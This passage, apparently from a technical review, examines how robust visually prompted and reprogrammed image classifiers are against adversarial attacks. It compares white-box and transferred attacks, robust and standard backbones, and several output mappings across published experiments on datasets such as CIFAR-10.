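Each penalty stops falling at −0.1, so training doesn't keep widening a lead that is already big enough. The total loss is the original loss plus three times the sum of the penalties.

The mismatch penalty accounted for most of the improvement. By itself it raised clean accuracy from 19.7% to 40.0% and robust accuracy from 13.9% to 25.4%. Adding the selection penalty brought these to 57.0% and 32.4%. The matching penalty added another half a point of clean accuracy and 2.4 points of robust accuracy, though by itself it made results worse.

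Joint class prompts roughly doubled both the clean and the robust accuracy of the single prompt. Conditional robust accuracy stayed at about 60%, so the robust gain came from classifying more clean images correctly, not from making correct answers harder to overturn. All three penalties, as the paper defines them, use clean images. Only the original loss includes an attack, and that attack uses the prompt of the true class, so training never exposes the selection rule to an attack.

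Chen and colleagues also compared their method with three other test-time defences, which protect a finished model by processing its inputs or activations while it runs. Their method took 1.4 times as long to run as the model alone, while the others took 59, 176 and 518 times as long. Ten prompts require ten copies of each picture, so the low figure probably depends on processing the copies in parallel, and it would be hard to maintain with hundreds of classes. Two of the slower defences had higher robust accuracy, at 50.6% and 40.3%, compared with 34.8% for Chen and colleagues' method.

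Those two figures are doubtful. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, had already attacked all three defences with methods designed for each. The defence with 50.6% in the comparison kept only 5.6% in their test, at a quarter of the usual budget, and its inventors had reported just 11% at 8/255. The one with 40.3% kept 33.7%. The networks differed, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but an ordinary PGD-10 attack is clearly a poor way to rank such defences. Croce and colleagues examined nine of them and found that the reported robustness was too high for all nine.

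### Whether the attacker knew about the prompts

The same doubt applies to the class prompts. Chen and colleagues define robust accuracy as accuracy on adversarial examples "against the victim model θ" after adding the prompt, where θ denotes the bare backbone. They therefore probably computed each perturbation on the unprompted ResNet-18 and added the prompt afterwards. They report no attack computed through the selection rule.

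If that reading is right, their 34.75% measures robustness to what is effectively a transferred attack, by an attacker who has the backbone but not the prompts. The figure's stability from 10 to 100 PGD steps would then not be evidence of robustness, because the extra steps only refine an attack on a different system that is already at 0% after ten steps.

An attack on the whole system would not have been hard to run. The ten numbers f_i(x + δ⁽ⁱ⁾) are the scores of an ordinary differentiable classifier that contains ten copies of the backbone, so PGD can use their gradients directly. Many test-time defences are difficult to attack because, unlike class prompts, they solve an optimisation problem for every image, and gradients through that process can vanish or be misleading.

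Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closest to running this test in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting*. They retested the class prompts on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, alongside their own successor method, PAP. They describe only the last two attacks in the table as using the prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Attack, and how the system picks a prompt | Class prompts: clean | Class prompts: robust | PAP: clean | PAP: robust |
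|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack without the prompts; highest of the ten scores | 52.17 | 32.26 | 86.59 | 38.33 |
| AutoAttack without the prompts; bare backbone's predicted label | 92.67 | 0.61 | 87.12 | 37.34 |
| 20 steps through the prompts, after retraining | 77.74 | 0.01 | 90.44 | 27.95 |
| 40 steps through the prompts, after retraining | 77.74 | 0.01 | 90.44 | 17.64 |

The first row is close to what Chen and colleagues had reported, which supports the reading that their attacker didn't use the prompts. When the attacker did use them, the model still classified only one picture in 10,000 correctly. Xu and colleagues had retrained the prompts rather than testing the originals, and their version was more accurate and may have been less robust as a result. They were also testing a competitor's method. But this is the only direct evidence on the point, and almost none of the robustness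 that Chen and colleagues reported remained.

A second limit of the 2022 experiment as evidence about adapted models is that its backbone already classified CIFAR-10 with 94.92% accuracy, so the prompt only had to defend against attacks and could start from zero. In visual reprogramming, the prompt also has to adapt the network to a new task. In *TARP-VP*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a prompt and a linear mapping on six ordinary backbones, and white-box robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 0 and 0.8%.

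### Newer prompts on standard backbones

PAP is the most direct successor. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave's amplitude, or strength, mostly reflects texture, and its phase, or position, mostly reflects shapes and edges. Xu and colleagues learn one phase prompt and one amplitude prompt per class, add them to the picture's phases and amplitudes, and convert the result back into pixels.

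At test time, PAP first runs the bare backbone to get a label and then applies that label's prompts, which takes two passes instead of ten. Under attack the bare backbone's label is always wrong, so the system always picks the wrong prompts. The older class prompts fail completely when they are chosen this way, as the second row of the table shows. PAP tolerates wrong prompts because its training includes attacked pictures with a randomly chosen wrong prompt, and penalises any that the backbone then misclassifies. Without this penalty, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing.

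PAP also complicates the argument from capacity. When Xu and colleagues replaced the class prompts with a single pair for all classes, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 37.3% to 31.8%, with clean accuracy at 87.5%. This fixed pair did far better than the fixed pixel pattern of 2022. That may be partly because PAP's prompt changes the attacker's perturbation, while an added pattern does not. On the standard ResNet-18, training reduced the weight of PAP's amplitude prompt to zero, so only the phase prompt had any effect. Shifting the phase of every wave by a fixed amount is a form of filtering, like a blur, so it alters the perturbation along with the picture.

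Filtering can look more effective than it is when the attacker doesn't know about it. Xu and colleagues found that blurring the images, without any prompt, gave the standard ResNet-18 25.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The network still isn't robust, since an attacker could include the blur in the gradient calculation. Much of the 37% that PAP achieved may also come from filtering that the attack didn't account for.

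The attack through the prompts is therefore the better guide to robustness, and PAP kept 17.64% accuracy after 40 steps of it. That is well above the older class prompts, but accuracy had fallen ten points since step 20, so more steps would probably lower it further. The attack also used the prompts of the true class and ignored the selection step, so an attack on the full pipeline could reduce accuracy more. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the backbone, PAP kept 47.04% under the same 40-step attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64×64 pictures in 200 classes, PAP on a larger standard backbone had only 5.3% robust accuracy, even when the attacker ignored the prompts.

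Retests on CLIP have not been encouraging either. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reran the class prompts of 2022 with 16 training images per class. Averaged over eleven datasets, they reached 31.7% clean accuracy and 14.4% under PGD-100 on the classes used for training. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), adversarially trained visual prompts raised CLIP's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 1.2% to 13.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 59.7% to 47.9%.

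Researchers working on token prompts ran into the same problem with testing, so *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) computes the attack through the prompts at every training step. No result so far shows that pixel-level prompts on a standard backbone give substantial robustness against an attacker who has the prompts. PAP does help against an attacker who lacks them. When Xu and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on perturbations computed on a different network, a VGG19, its accuracy was 16.9% without prompts and 51.9% with them.

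## The view that transferred attacks are the better test

Security testers normally trust white-box attacks more than transferred ones, but on this view prompted classifiers are an exception. Chen and colleagues argue in *TARP-VP* that white-box results depend so heavily on the backbone that they provide little information about the prompted system. They prefer to compute one attack on a separate model and use it against every system.

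### White-box results without a pattern

Chen and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 192×192, filled the border up to 224×224 with a pixel prompt, and learned a linear output mapping. They did this on six backbones, including Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, and ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255.

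| Backbone | Clean: ordinary training | Clean: adversarial prompting | Robust: ordinary training | Robust: adversarial prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.52 | 23.10 | 8.33 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.76 | 14.24 | 57.09 | 0 |
| Wide-ResNet50-2 | 80.91 | 12.15 | 40.29 | 0 |
| ViT | 91.50 | 27.78 | 19.28 | 0 |
| Swin | 92.00 | 34.65 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | 97.97 | 40.69 | 43.22 | 0 |

After ordinary training, robust accuracy does not vary consistently with the backbone's size, type or clean accuracy. Each figure comes from the epoch (one pass through the training pictures) with the highest robust accuracy. That epoch came early, and robust accuracy then fell until it levelled off. The table therefore overstates the robustness a user would get, since a user would normally finish the training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the early peaks mostly reflect whatever robustness the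 backbone happened to have on the new pictures, and that the prompt contributes little.

Adversarial prompting removed almost all robustness and most of the clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacks were unsuitable for training because they depended on a backbone trained on a different kind of image. This can't be the whole explanation, because clean accuracy still fell to 28% when Chen, Lorenz and colleagues trained a single adversarial prompt in 2022 with a backbone that had been trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

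### One attack for every system

In the alternative test, the attacker computes the perturbations on a separate model, called a surrogate. Chen and colleagues ran PGD on a surrogate, mainly a ResNet-18, and gave the perturbed images to each prompted system, which enlarged them and added its border as usual. The perturbations do not depend on the system's backbone, prompt or output mapping.

The main argument of those who prefer transferred attacks is that the attack has the same strength whichever backbone is tested. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues write that it is "hard to draw consistent conclusions" from the white-box results, whereas the transferred results were consistent across backbones. Robust accuracy rose with backbone size, from below 45% on the three ResNets to between 50 and 60% on ViT and Swin, and to nearly 90% on ConvNeXt and EVA, a large vision transformer.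 Replacing the surrogate with a bigger one, WRN-34-10, changed the results by at most 3.3 percentage points.

But a test can give consistent results without measuring robustness. The Swin system kept 57.8% accuracy under the transferred attack, although the white-box attack had defeated it on every picture. ResNet-152 did the reverse, keeping 57.09% under the white-box attack but only 35.99% under the transferred one. A white-box attacker could submit the same ResNet-18 perturbations, so a competent white-box attack should have left no more than about 36%. The white-box test must have been too weak on this backbone, which would also help to explain why other studies found no such robustness on standard backbones. The lack of a pattern may be partly due to this weakness in the test.

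When Chen and colleagues halved the perturbation budget to 4/255, accuracy under transferred attack fell slightly, from 35.61% to 33.19% on ResNet-50 and from 89.11% to 86.86% on ConvNeXt, even though a weaker attack should leave more images correctly classified. Either the results vary a lot between runs, or this measure barely responds to perturbation size.

### Transferred adversarial training

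Chen and colleagues also used the surrogate for training. Their method solves

min over δ, W, b of the average of L( W · f_S( g(x + γₛ) + δ ⊙ M ) + b, y )

where γₛ is the perturbation that PGD-10 finds on the surrogate. In ordinary adversarial prompting, PGD searches for the perturbation that most harms the current prompt. Here γₛ takes no account of the prompt, so training is closer to learning from pictures with an unusual kind of noise. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the attack doesn't change while the prompt is learning to resist it.

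The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, with PGD-20 on a ResNet-18 as the attack.

| Backbone | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: under attack | Transferred training: clean | Transferred training: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.30 | 35.61 | 70.37 | 63.01 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.51 | 35.99 | 77.08 | 63.95 |
| Wide-ResNet50-2 | 86.78 | 39.76 | 70.42 | 62.86 |
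| ViT | 92.67 | 51.95 | 86.64 | 75.34 |
| Swin | 92.71 | 57.80 | 89.74 | 79.14 |
| ConvNeXt | 98.28 | 89.11 | 98.02 | 91.63 |
| EVA | 98.54 | 87.40 | 98.32 | 92.43 |

The ResNet-50 system gained 27 points under attack and lost 16 on clean images. ConvNeXt gained only 2.5 points, but it had little left to gain and lost almost no clean accuracy. On the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, the gains ranged from 3 points on ConvNeXt to 24 on ResNet-50. The method also takes fairly little compute because PGD runs on the small surrogate instead of the backbone. An epoch on ResNet-50 took 671 seconds, compared with 251 for ordinary training.

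Adversarial training usually makes a network more vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether an image was in the training data. Transferred training instead cut the attacker's success rate from 68.9% to 55.3% on ResNet-50 and from 80.1% to 50.3% on ConvNeXt. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

These gains in robustness may not extend to other attacks, since Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-18 surrogate for both training and testing. In *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), for example, Zheng, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned three vision transformers on CIFAR-10 pictures that all carried the same perturbation, computed on the public backbone. The models classified at least 97% of pictures correctly under that attack, but accuracy fell to about 25% on two of the three when each picture had its own perturbation, also computed on the public backbone. Training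 on the separate perturbations instead gave at least 87% accuracy under both attacks.

### Attackers who can download the backbone

A ResNet-18 is a poor stand-in for a real attacker. An attacker who lacks the prompt can often still download the backbone and compute perturbations on the exact network inside the target. All they need is a loss that works without the new task's labels. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, use

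max over ‖γ‖ ≤ ε of 1 − cos( h(x + γ), h(x) )

where h(x) is the vector of features that the backbone computes for picture x. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker runs PGD on this loss, which pushes the picture's features away from their original direction. Any classifier that relies on those features is then likely to go wrong, whatever its labels are.

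Arakelyan and colleagues adapted 21 public backbones to four datasets and compared about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and target models that shared a backbone. When only the target's final layers were new, the attacks did nearly as well as white-box ones. Knowing the backbone's weights was at least as useful as knowing everything else about how the target was trained. They also report that the feature attack beat a strong black-box method, but they allowed that method only ten queries per picture, while such methods typically need thousands.

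Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, ran a similar attack on three self-supervised vision transformers, which are trained on unlabelled images. They tested on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% to 9.9% with a new linear classifier on the frozen backbone, 10.4% to 15.6% after LoRA, and 84.5% to 92.4% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, made attacks computed on the public backbone much less effective, but LoRA's low-rank correction weakened them only slightly.

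Zheng and colleagues found much less protection from full fine-tuning. Under their attack, fully fine-tuned models misclassified an average of 93.1% of pictures over ten datasets, compared with 95.2% for LoRA and 95.3% for a type of adapter. These figures include pictures that the models got wrong without an attack. They allowed a budget of 10/255, whereas Pulfer and colleagues limited the typical change to about 2.5/255. They also targeted the layers where the clean and attacked features differed most, rather than only the final output. Early layers often compute general features such as edges, which fine-tuning may change little. When the backbone was adversarially pretrained, the error rate under the same attack was below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA.

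The most direct comparison between related and unrelated surrogates comes from detectors of AI-generated pictures. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked detectors that consist of a frozen backbone and a small classifier. Their attacker knows the backbone and trains a substitute for the classifier. At ε = 8/255, the attack fooled the CLIP detector on every picture it had previously classified correctly, and the Swin detector on 99%. Perturbations computed on CLIP fooled the Swin detector only about 56% of the time, and those computed on Swin fooled the CLIP detector at a similar rate. DINOv2, one of the self-supervised transformers that Pulfer and colleagues had tested, was harder to attack. Perturbations fooled its detector 56% of the time when computed on DINOv2 and 8 to 10% when computed on a different backbone. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) extends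 this kind of attack to models built on public video backbones.

The surrogate's training also affects how well attacks transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared standard and adversarially trained (robust) surrogates on ImageNet at ε = 16/255. Attacks from standard surrogates left standard targets with 32.9% accuracy, and attacks from robust surrogates left them with 26.6%. The gap was far larger for robust targets, at 48.1% and 13.2%. Testing with a single standard surrogate would therefore exaggerate a prompted system's robustness most when its backbone is robust. Awad and colleagues also found that PGD transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers, so they used a different attack. Chen and colleagues used PGD on a convolutional surrogate to attack ViT, Swin and EVA.

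### When a secret prompt helps

None of these backbone attacks was tried on a pixel prompt, which differs from LoRA or a new classifier in that it changes the backbone's input. The nearest evidence is the retest of the 2022 class prompts by Xu and colleagues, in which keeping the prompts secret accounted for nearly all of the robustness gain.

An attacker could probably do better by training a substitute prompt on similar pictures than by ignoring the prompt. Musso and colleagues found that a substitute classifier trained on 100 real and 100 fake pictures from the CLIP detector's own training set was enough to fool the detector 98.5% of the time. The rate fell to 70% when they used a different dataset and didn't know how the owner had altered the training pictures. Keeping the data secret therefore helped more than keeping the classifier secret. A substitute prompt shouldn't need many pictures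 either, since Chen and colleagues trained a Swin system on only 1,000 and got higher robustness to transferred attacks than with the full training set.

The size and position of the picture on the canvas may also matter. Pulfer and colleagues note that their perturbations stop working well after resizing or flipping, so an attacker who guesses the wrong layout could lose much of the effect. But there are only a few common layouts, and the attacker can compute one perturbation that works on several. A prompt probably hides more when it fills most of the canvas than when it is a narrow border. *TARP-VP* uses a narrow border, with the picture taking up 73% of the area.

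Keeping the prompt secret doesn't protect against an attacker who can send many pictures and read the scores, which is all that Square Attack requires. The prompt file could also leak, which is why Xu and colleagues tested attacks through their prompts. After a leak, the owner could train a new prompt with little compute, but it might be similar enough to the old one for the same perturbations to work.

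Chen and colleagues have a good reason for wanting a fixed attack. If every system receives the same perturbed images, a difference in the results can't come from one attack being better tuned than another. This works well for comparing two prompts on one backbone but less well for comparing backbones, because the same perturbations may transfer easily to one and hardly at all to another, as they did with CLIP and DINOv2. Computing the fixed attack on the public backbone would keep the comparison between prompts fair and would also represent an attacker who has downloaded the backbone but doesn't have the prompt.

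## How much comes from the backbone and how much from adversarial training

An experiment has to vary both the backbone and the way the prompt is trained to show how much each contributes to robustness. Zhou and colleagues did this with a standard and a robust version of the same backbone. For each version, they learned one set of prompts on clean images (ordinary prompting) and another on attacked images (adversarial prompting).

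### The four combinations

Zhou and colleagues used ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and XCiT-S12 as backbones. XCiT-S12 is a small vision transformer whose attention compares feature channels instead of image patches. The robust versions of the backbones were adversarially trained on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. To adapt the backbones to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the GTSRB traffic signs, they combined padding or a full-image prompt with each of four output mappings: random, frequency-based, iterative and linear. They trained against PGD-10, tested against PGD-20 at the same ε, and averaged three runs. For ResNet-50 they report only padding with a linear mapping on traffic signs.

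The table shows XCiT-S12 with a full-image prompt and a linear mapping, the most accurate combination. All figures are percentages.

| Backbone | Prompting | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-100: robust | CIFAR-100: clean | Traffic signs: robust | Traffic signs: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 12.09 | 93.84 | 0.78 | 77.28 | 1.74 | 88.70 |
| Standard | Adversarial | 44.39 | 74.48 | 24.55 | 52.91 | 42.66 | 87.89 |
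| Robust | Ordinary | 38.52 | 91.96 | 22.02 | 74.06 | 20.85 | 80.62 |
| Robust | Adversarial | 57.09 | 89.62 | 37.99 | 72.88 | 50.37 | 79.88 |

On all three tasks, either measure helps by itself, and the two together work best. At this budget, the same was true of the other systems with a linear mapping on these tasks. (The 12.09% in the first row is odd, since the same standard backbone scored 0% under attack on ImageNet. The attack may have been too weak in that case.)

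Another reason to start from a robust backbone is that training the prompt adversarially then lowers clean accuracy much less. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 19 points with the standard XCiT and 2 points with the robust one. With ResNet-18, it fell by 42 points on the standard backbone and 4 points on the robust one.

The second row is surprising because adversarial prompting on standard backbones failed in other studies. In *TARP-VP*, Chen and colleagues got at most 0.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way. They allowed perturbations twice as large, but that explains only part of the gap, because Zhou and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 still had 18.35% robust accuracy when they trained and tested it at 8/255.

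### How much robustness ordinary prompting loses

Conditional robust accuracy, the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack, gives a rough measure of how much robustness carries over from the backbone. On ImageNet, the robust XCiT classifies 70.60% of images correctly without an attack and 39.86% under attack, a share of about 56%. With an ordinary full-image prompt and a linear mapping, the share falls to 42% on CIFAR-10, 30% on CIFAR-100 and 26% on traffic signs. By this measure, the prompted system loses a quarter of the backbone's robustness on CIFAR-10 and more than half on traffic signs.

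The real loss is probably larger, because the new tasks are easier to defend. An attacker on CIFAR-10 controls far fewer pixel values than one on ImageNet, and the system enlarges the image after the attack. The usual bilinear enlargement averages neighbouring values, so the enlarged perturbation stays within the same budget, and an ImageNet attacker could also have used it. Ten classes are also easier to keep apart than 1,000.

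Adversarial prompting on the same backbone brings the share back up to 64% on CIFAR-10, 52% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on traffic signs. The backbone's weights are identical in both cases, so it must still compute features that are hard to attack. Training a prompt and a linear layer only on clean pictures doesn't specifically favor those features, and the prompt and layer probably rely on others that are easier to attack but happen to predict the new labels.

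Inherited robustness also fades quickly once the attacker exceeds the budget used in pretraining. With a full-image prompt and a linear mapping, an ordinary prompt on the robust ResNet-18 had 35.20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 but only 5.37% at 8/255. The backbone's own robust accuracy on ImageNet fell less, from 26.07% to 9.88%. At the larger budget, adversarial prompting on the standard ResNet-18 beat ordinary prompting on the robust one on all three tasks. This comparison favors the adversarial prompts, because Zhou and colleagues trained them at 8/255, while the robust backbone's pretraining used only 4/255. However, someone who downloads a robust backbone can choose the training budget for the prompt but not for the backbone.

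### Which of the two adds more

Zhou and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds little compared with a robust backbone. They reach this conclusion by switching to the robust backbone first and adding adversarial training afterwards. In the CIFAR-10 columns above, the first step raises robust accuracy by 26.4 points and the second by 18.6. In the opposite order, adversarial training adds 32.3 points and the robust backbone then adds 12.7. The gains from the two measures overlap, and the shared part is counted toward whichever comes first.

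A fairer comparison averages over both orders. Write R(b, p) for robust accuracy, where b is 1 for a robust backbone and 0 for a standard one, and p is 1 for adversarial prompting and 0 for ordinary. The average effects are

prompting: ½ · [ R(0,1) − R(0,0) + R(1,1) − R(1,0) ]

backbone: ½ · [ R(1,0) − R(0,0) + R(1,1) − R(0,1) ]

Subtracting the second average from the first leaves R(0,1) − R(1,0), so the measure that does better alone also has the larger average effect. On CIFAR-10, the average effect is 25.4 points for adversarial prompting and 19.6 for the backbone. On traffic signs, the averages are 35.2 and 13.4 points, respectively.

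Applied to every combination of prompt and mapping, this comparison gives opposite answers for the two backbones that Zhou and colleagues report in full:

| Task | XCiT-S12: adversarial prompting adds more | ResNet-18: adversarial prompting adds more |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 of 8 combinations | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Traffic signs | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Some of these comparisons mean little, because with a random mapping on CIFAR-100 both systems are near the 1% expected from guessing. Still, the authors' summary fits ResNet-18 well and XCiT poorly. The one exception on ResNet-18 is the full-image prompt with a linear mapping on traffic signs, where adversarial prompting alone gave 37.16% and the robust backbone alone gave 16.32%. This is also the best ResNet-18 system for traffic signs. Even when the two are added in the authors' order, adversarial training added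 more than the backbone on traffic signs for every XCiT system with a full-image prompt. The authors don't discuss why the two architectures differ.

In a few cases the robust backbone did worse than the standard one. When Zhou and colleagues trained with TRADES on traffic signs, using a full-image prompt and an iterative mapping, the standard XCiT reached 41.14% robust and 68.44% clean accuracy, while the robust XCiT reached only 28.70% and 49.65%. With a linear mapping, the robust XCiT had higher robust accuracy (59.22% against 53.66%) but lower clean accuracy.

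### Separating the output mapping from the prompt

Much of the variation between the systems in the table comes from the output mapping. They all use the robust XCiT and adversarial prompting, and differ only in the prompt and the mapping.

| Prompt | Mapping | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-10: clean | Traffic signs: robust | Traffic signs: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Iterative, one-to-one | 22.79 | 35.90 | 9.79 | 12.04 |
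| Padding | Linear | 43.59 | 64.04 | 24.92 | 42.76 |
| Full-image | Iterative, one-to-one | 25.62 | 44.29 | 29.58 | 48.34 |
| Full-image | Linear | 57.09 | 89.62 | 50.37 | 79.88 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing the iterative mapping with a linear one adds 21 points of robust accuracy with a padding prompt and 31 with a full-image prompt. Changing the prompt from padding to full-image adds only 3 points with the iterative mapping and 14 with the linear one. On traffic signs, the prompt matters slightly more than the mapping.

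The linear mapping helps mainly by raising accuracy on clean images. With a full-image prompt on traffic signs, it raised clean accuracy by 32 points, but the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack rose only from 61% to 63%. With padding, that share fell from 81% to 58%, because the iterative system had classified only 12% of the signs correctly without an attack, and these were presumably the easy ones.

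A theoretical paper explains why one-to-one mappings cost so much accuracy. Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, study backbones that return only a label. They compare the best possible reprogrammed system with the best possible classifier of any kind, and show that for a given input transformation the gap in error is the sum of two parts:

gap = (information lost in the old labels) + (restriction of the output mapping)

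The first part appears when images from different new classes receive the same old label, because no mapping can then tell them apart. The second appears when the old labels do separate the new classes but the mapping is too restricted to use them all. Suppose the backbone labels 60% of cat images "tabby" and 40% "Persian cat". A one-to-one mapping can assign only one of these labels to "cat", so it misses the cats given the other label, even though both labels identify cats.

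An experiment with handwritten digits by Ye and colleagues shows that neither the input transformation nor the label mapping can make up for the other. A small network had learned to read upright digits, and the new task was to say whether a digit turned by 90° was odd or even. The error was 1% when the system could rotate the input and freely assign "odd" or "even" to each of the ten old labels. It was 40% without the rotation, and 36% with the rotation but a mapping that could only split the digits at a threshold, such as 0 to 4 against 5 to 9. Ye and colleagues don't consider attacks, but a picture that the system misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error under attack, so these limits on clean accuracy also limit robust accuracy.

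### Whether the number of parameters explains the gains

Zhou and colleagues suggest that adversarial prompting is limited by its small number of trainable parameters, because it gained more with the linear mapping and with image-dependent masks. But the gains don't match the number of added parameters well. On CIFAR-10 with padding, the linear mapping adds only 7% more trainable parameters, yet the benefit of adversarial training with the robust XCiT rose from 2 points to 12. A full-image prompt has only about 2% more parameters than padding around a 32×32 picture, but on traffic signs with an iterative mapping, the benefit rose from 1 point to 24.

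What the parameters can do seems to matter more than how many there are. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes an earlier linear model of reprogramming that helps to explain this. To a first approximation, adding a pattern δ to n pictures changes the average loss by

δ · (1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ)

where ∇L(xᵢ) is the gradient for picture i. The prompt can only use the average gradient, so if different pictures need changes in different directions, their gradients cancel and the prompt achieves little. The attacker, who treats each picture separately, has no such problem. A linear mapping avoids the cancellation in a different way, since it can give each new class its own combination of the 1,000 scores.

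The same approximation may explain why prompts are less accurate on robust backbones. Adversarial training tends to make the gradients smaller, which weakens both the attacker and the prompt. With padding, a linear mapping and ordinary training, clean accuracy on traffic signs was 65.30% on the standard XCiT and 43.36% on the robust one. But the prompt has a much larger budget than the attacker, so the approximation is only a rough guide to how well the prompt will do.

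Zhou and colleagues did not run a useful control, training the linear mapping alone and leaving the prompt untouched, so it is unknown how much of the 57.09% on CIFAR-10 depends on having a prompt. Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) ran this control for clean accuracy in *You Only Reprogram Once*. They left the prompt at its starting values, passed the training images through a standard ResNet-18 once, and calculated a linear mapping from each class's average scores and how the scores vary together. Over twelve datasets with enlarged images, this gave 69.1% average accuracy, compared with 60.8% from training a full-image prompt and a linear mapping together for 200 epochs.

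The trained prompt was better on only two of the twelve datasets, traffic signs (89.5% against 75.9%) and house numbers (83.7% against 60.6%). Both are unlike the photographs in ImageNet. On the other ten, a well-chosen mapping made the prompt unnecessary. If the same is true under attack, much of the robustness attributed to the prompt on CIFAR-10 comes from a robust linear classifier on top of the backbone's scores, and the prompt itself helps mainly on tasks such as traffic signs. This is a guess, because Li, Ansari and colleagues didn't test any attacks.

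### Distance between the tasks

Zhou and colleagues point out that the choice of prompt affects robustness more on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, and attribute this to how much each dataset differs from ImageNet. Like ImageNet, CIFAR-10 contains everyday objects and animals. Traffic signs differ from ImageNet in style and context, so a good input transformation has more to correct. The two 2026 papers make this explanation more plausible, since they also find that changing the input helps when the backbone's labels don't already separate the new classes.

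Distance predicts less well how much robustness an ordinary prompt inherits. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment on four datasets of larger photographs, resized to 128×128. The table again shows XCiT-S12 with a full-image prompt and a linear mapping. It omits ordinary prompting on the standard backbone, where robust accuracy was below 0.3% on all four datasets.

| Task (classes) | Standard, adversarial: robust | Standard, adversarial: clean | Robust, ordinary: robust | Robust, ordinary: clean | Robust, adversarial: robust | Robust, adversarial: clean |
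|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (37) | 4.00 | 35.97 | 38.07 | 85.90 | 47.14 | 86.55 |
| Flowers (102) | 0.04 | 26.85 | 26.46 | 70.17 | 39.93 | 72.35 |
| Food (101) | 5.82 | 12.30 | 9.27 | 57.77 | 23.26 | 52.80 |
| Scenes (397) | 6.71 | 20.02 | 7.97 | 56.30 | 24.31 | 58.49 |

With an ordinary prompt on the robust backbone, 44% of correct answers on pets survived the attack, compared with 38% on flowers, 26% on traffic signs, 16% on food and 14% on scenes. Food and scenes did worse than traffic signs even though they are ordinary photographs. Pets may do well because ImageNet's labels include more than a hundred dog breeds, so the backbone has already learned to tell breeds apart under attack. That wouldn't explain flowers, which did nearly as well although ImageNet has very few of them. The number of classes doesn't explain the differences either, since flowers and food have almost the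 same number.

With adversarial prompting, the standard backbone reached at most 7% robust accuracy on these four datasets, far below the 43% it reached on traffic signs and 44% on CIFAR-10, which both have small images. A second transformer, a small ViT with convolutional layers at the input, reached 3 to 13%. A shortage of training images might explain the result on the flowers dataset, which has about 1,000, but not the result on the scenes dataset, which has about 80,000.

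Image size is a more likely reason. An attacker on a 128×128 image chooses 49,152 values, sixteen times as many as on a CIFAR image, and can make much finer patterns. Enlarging a 32×32 image to 224×224 smooths every perturbation, and a standard backbone may be easier to defend against smooth changes. If so, the good results for adversarial prompting on standard backbones depend on small images and wouldn't carry over to most current uses. Zhou and colleagues could have checked this by shrinking the pet photographs to 32×32 and repeating the test.

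They also tested ResNet-18 on chest X-rays, which are as far from ImageNet as traffic signs are. With a full-image prompt and a linear mapping, adversarial prompting gave 54.30% robust accuracy on the standard backbone and 55.86% on the robust one, compared with 9.57% for an ordinary prompt on the robust backbone. This looks like another case where nearly all the robustness comes from adversarially training the prompt. However, an ordinary prompt on the standard backbone apparently kept 40.23% robust accuracy, which is hard to believe and casts doubt on the attack.

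The results on larger photographs support the view that robustness is inherited from the backbone, since a standard backbone had almost no robustness there whatever the prompt, and the robust backbone also preserved clean accuracy. But an ordinary prompt does not pass on all of the backbone's robustness, because adversarial prompting raised robust accuracy by between 9 and 30 points on every dataset in the two tables for XCiT. The strongest evidence for training robustness into the prompt comes from traffic signs. The evidence that this training can replace a robust backbone comes from low-resolution images.

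### Replications and related results

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment. Li and colleagues' comparison of backbones is a partial check. Its results for ordinary prompts are in the same direction, but it used a one-step attack and one-to-one mappings.

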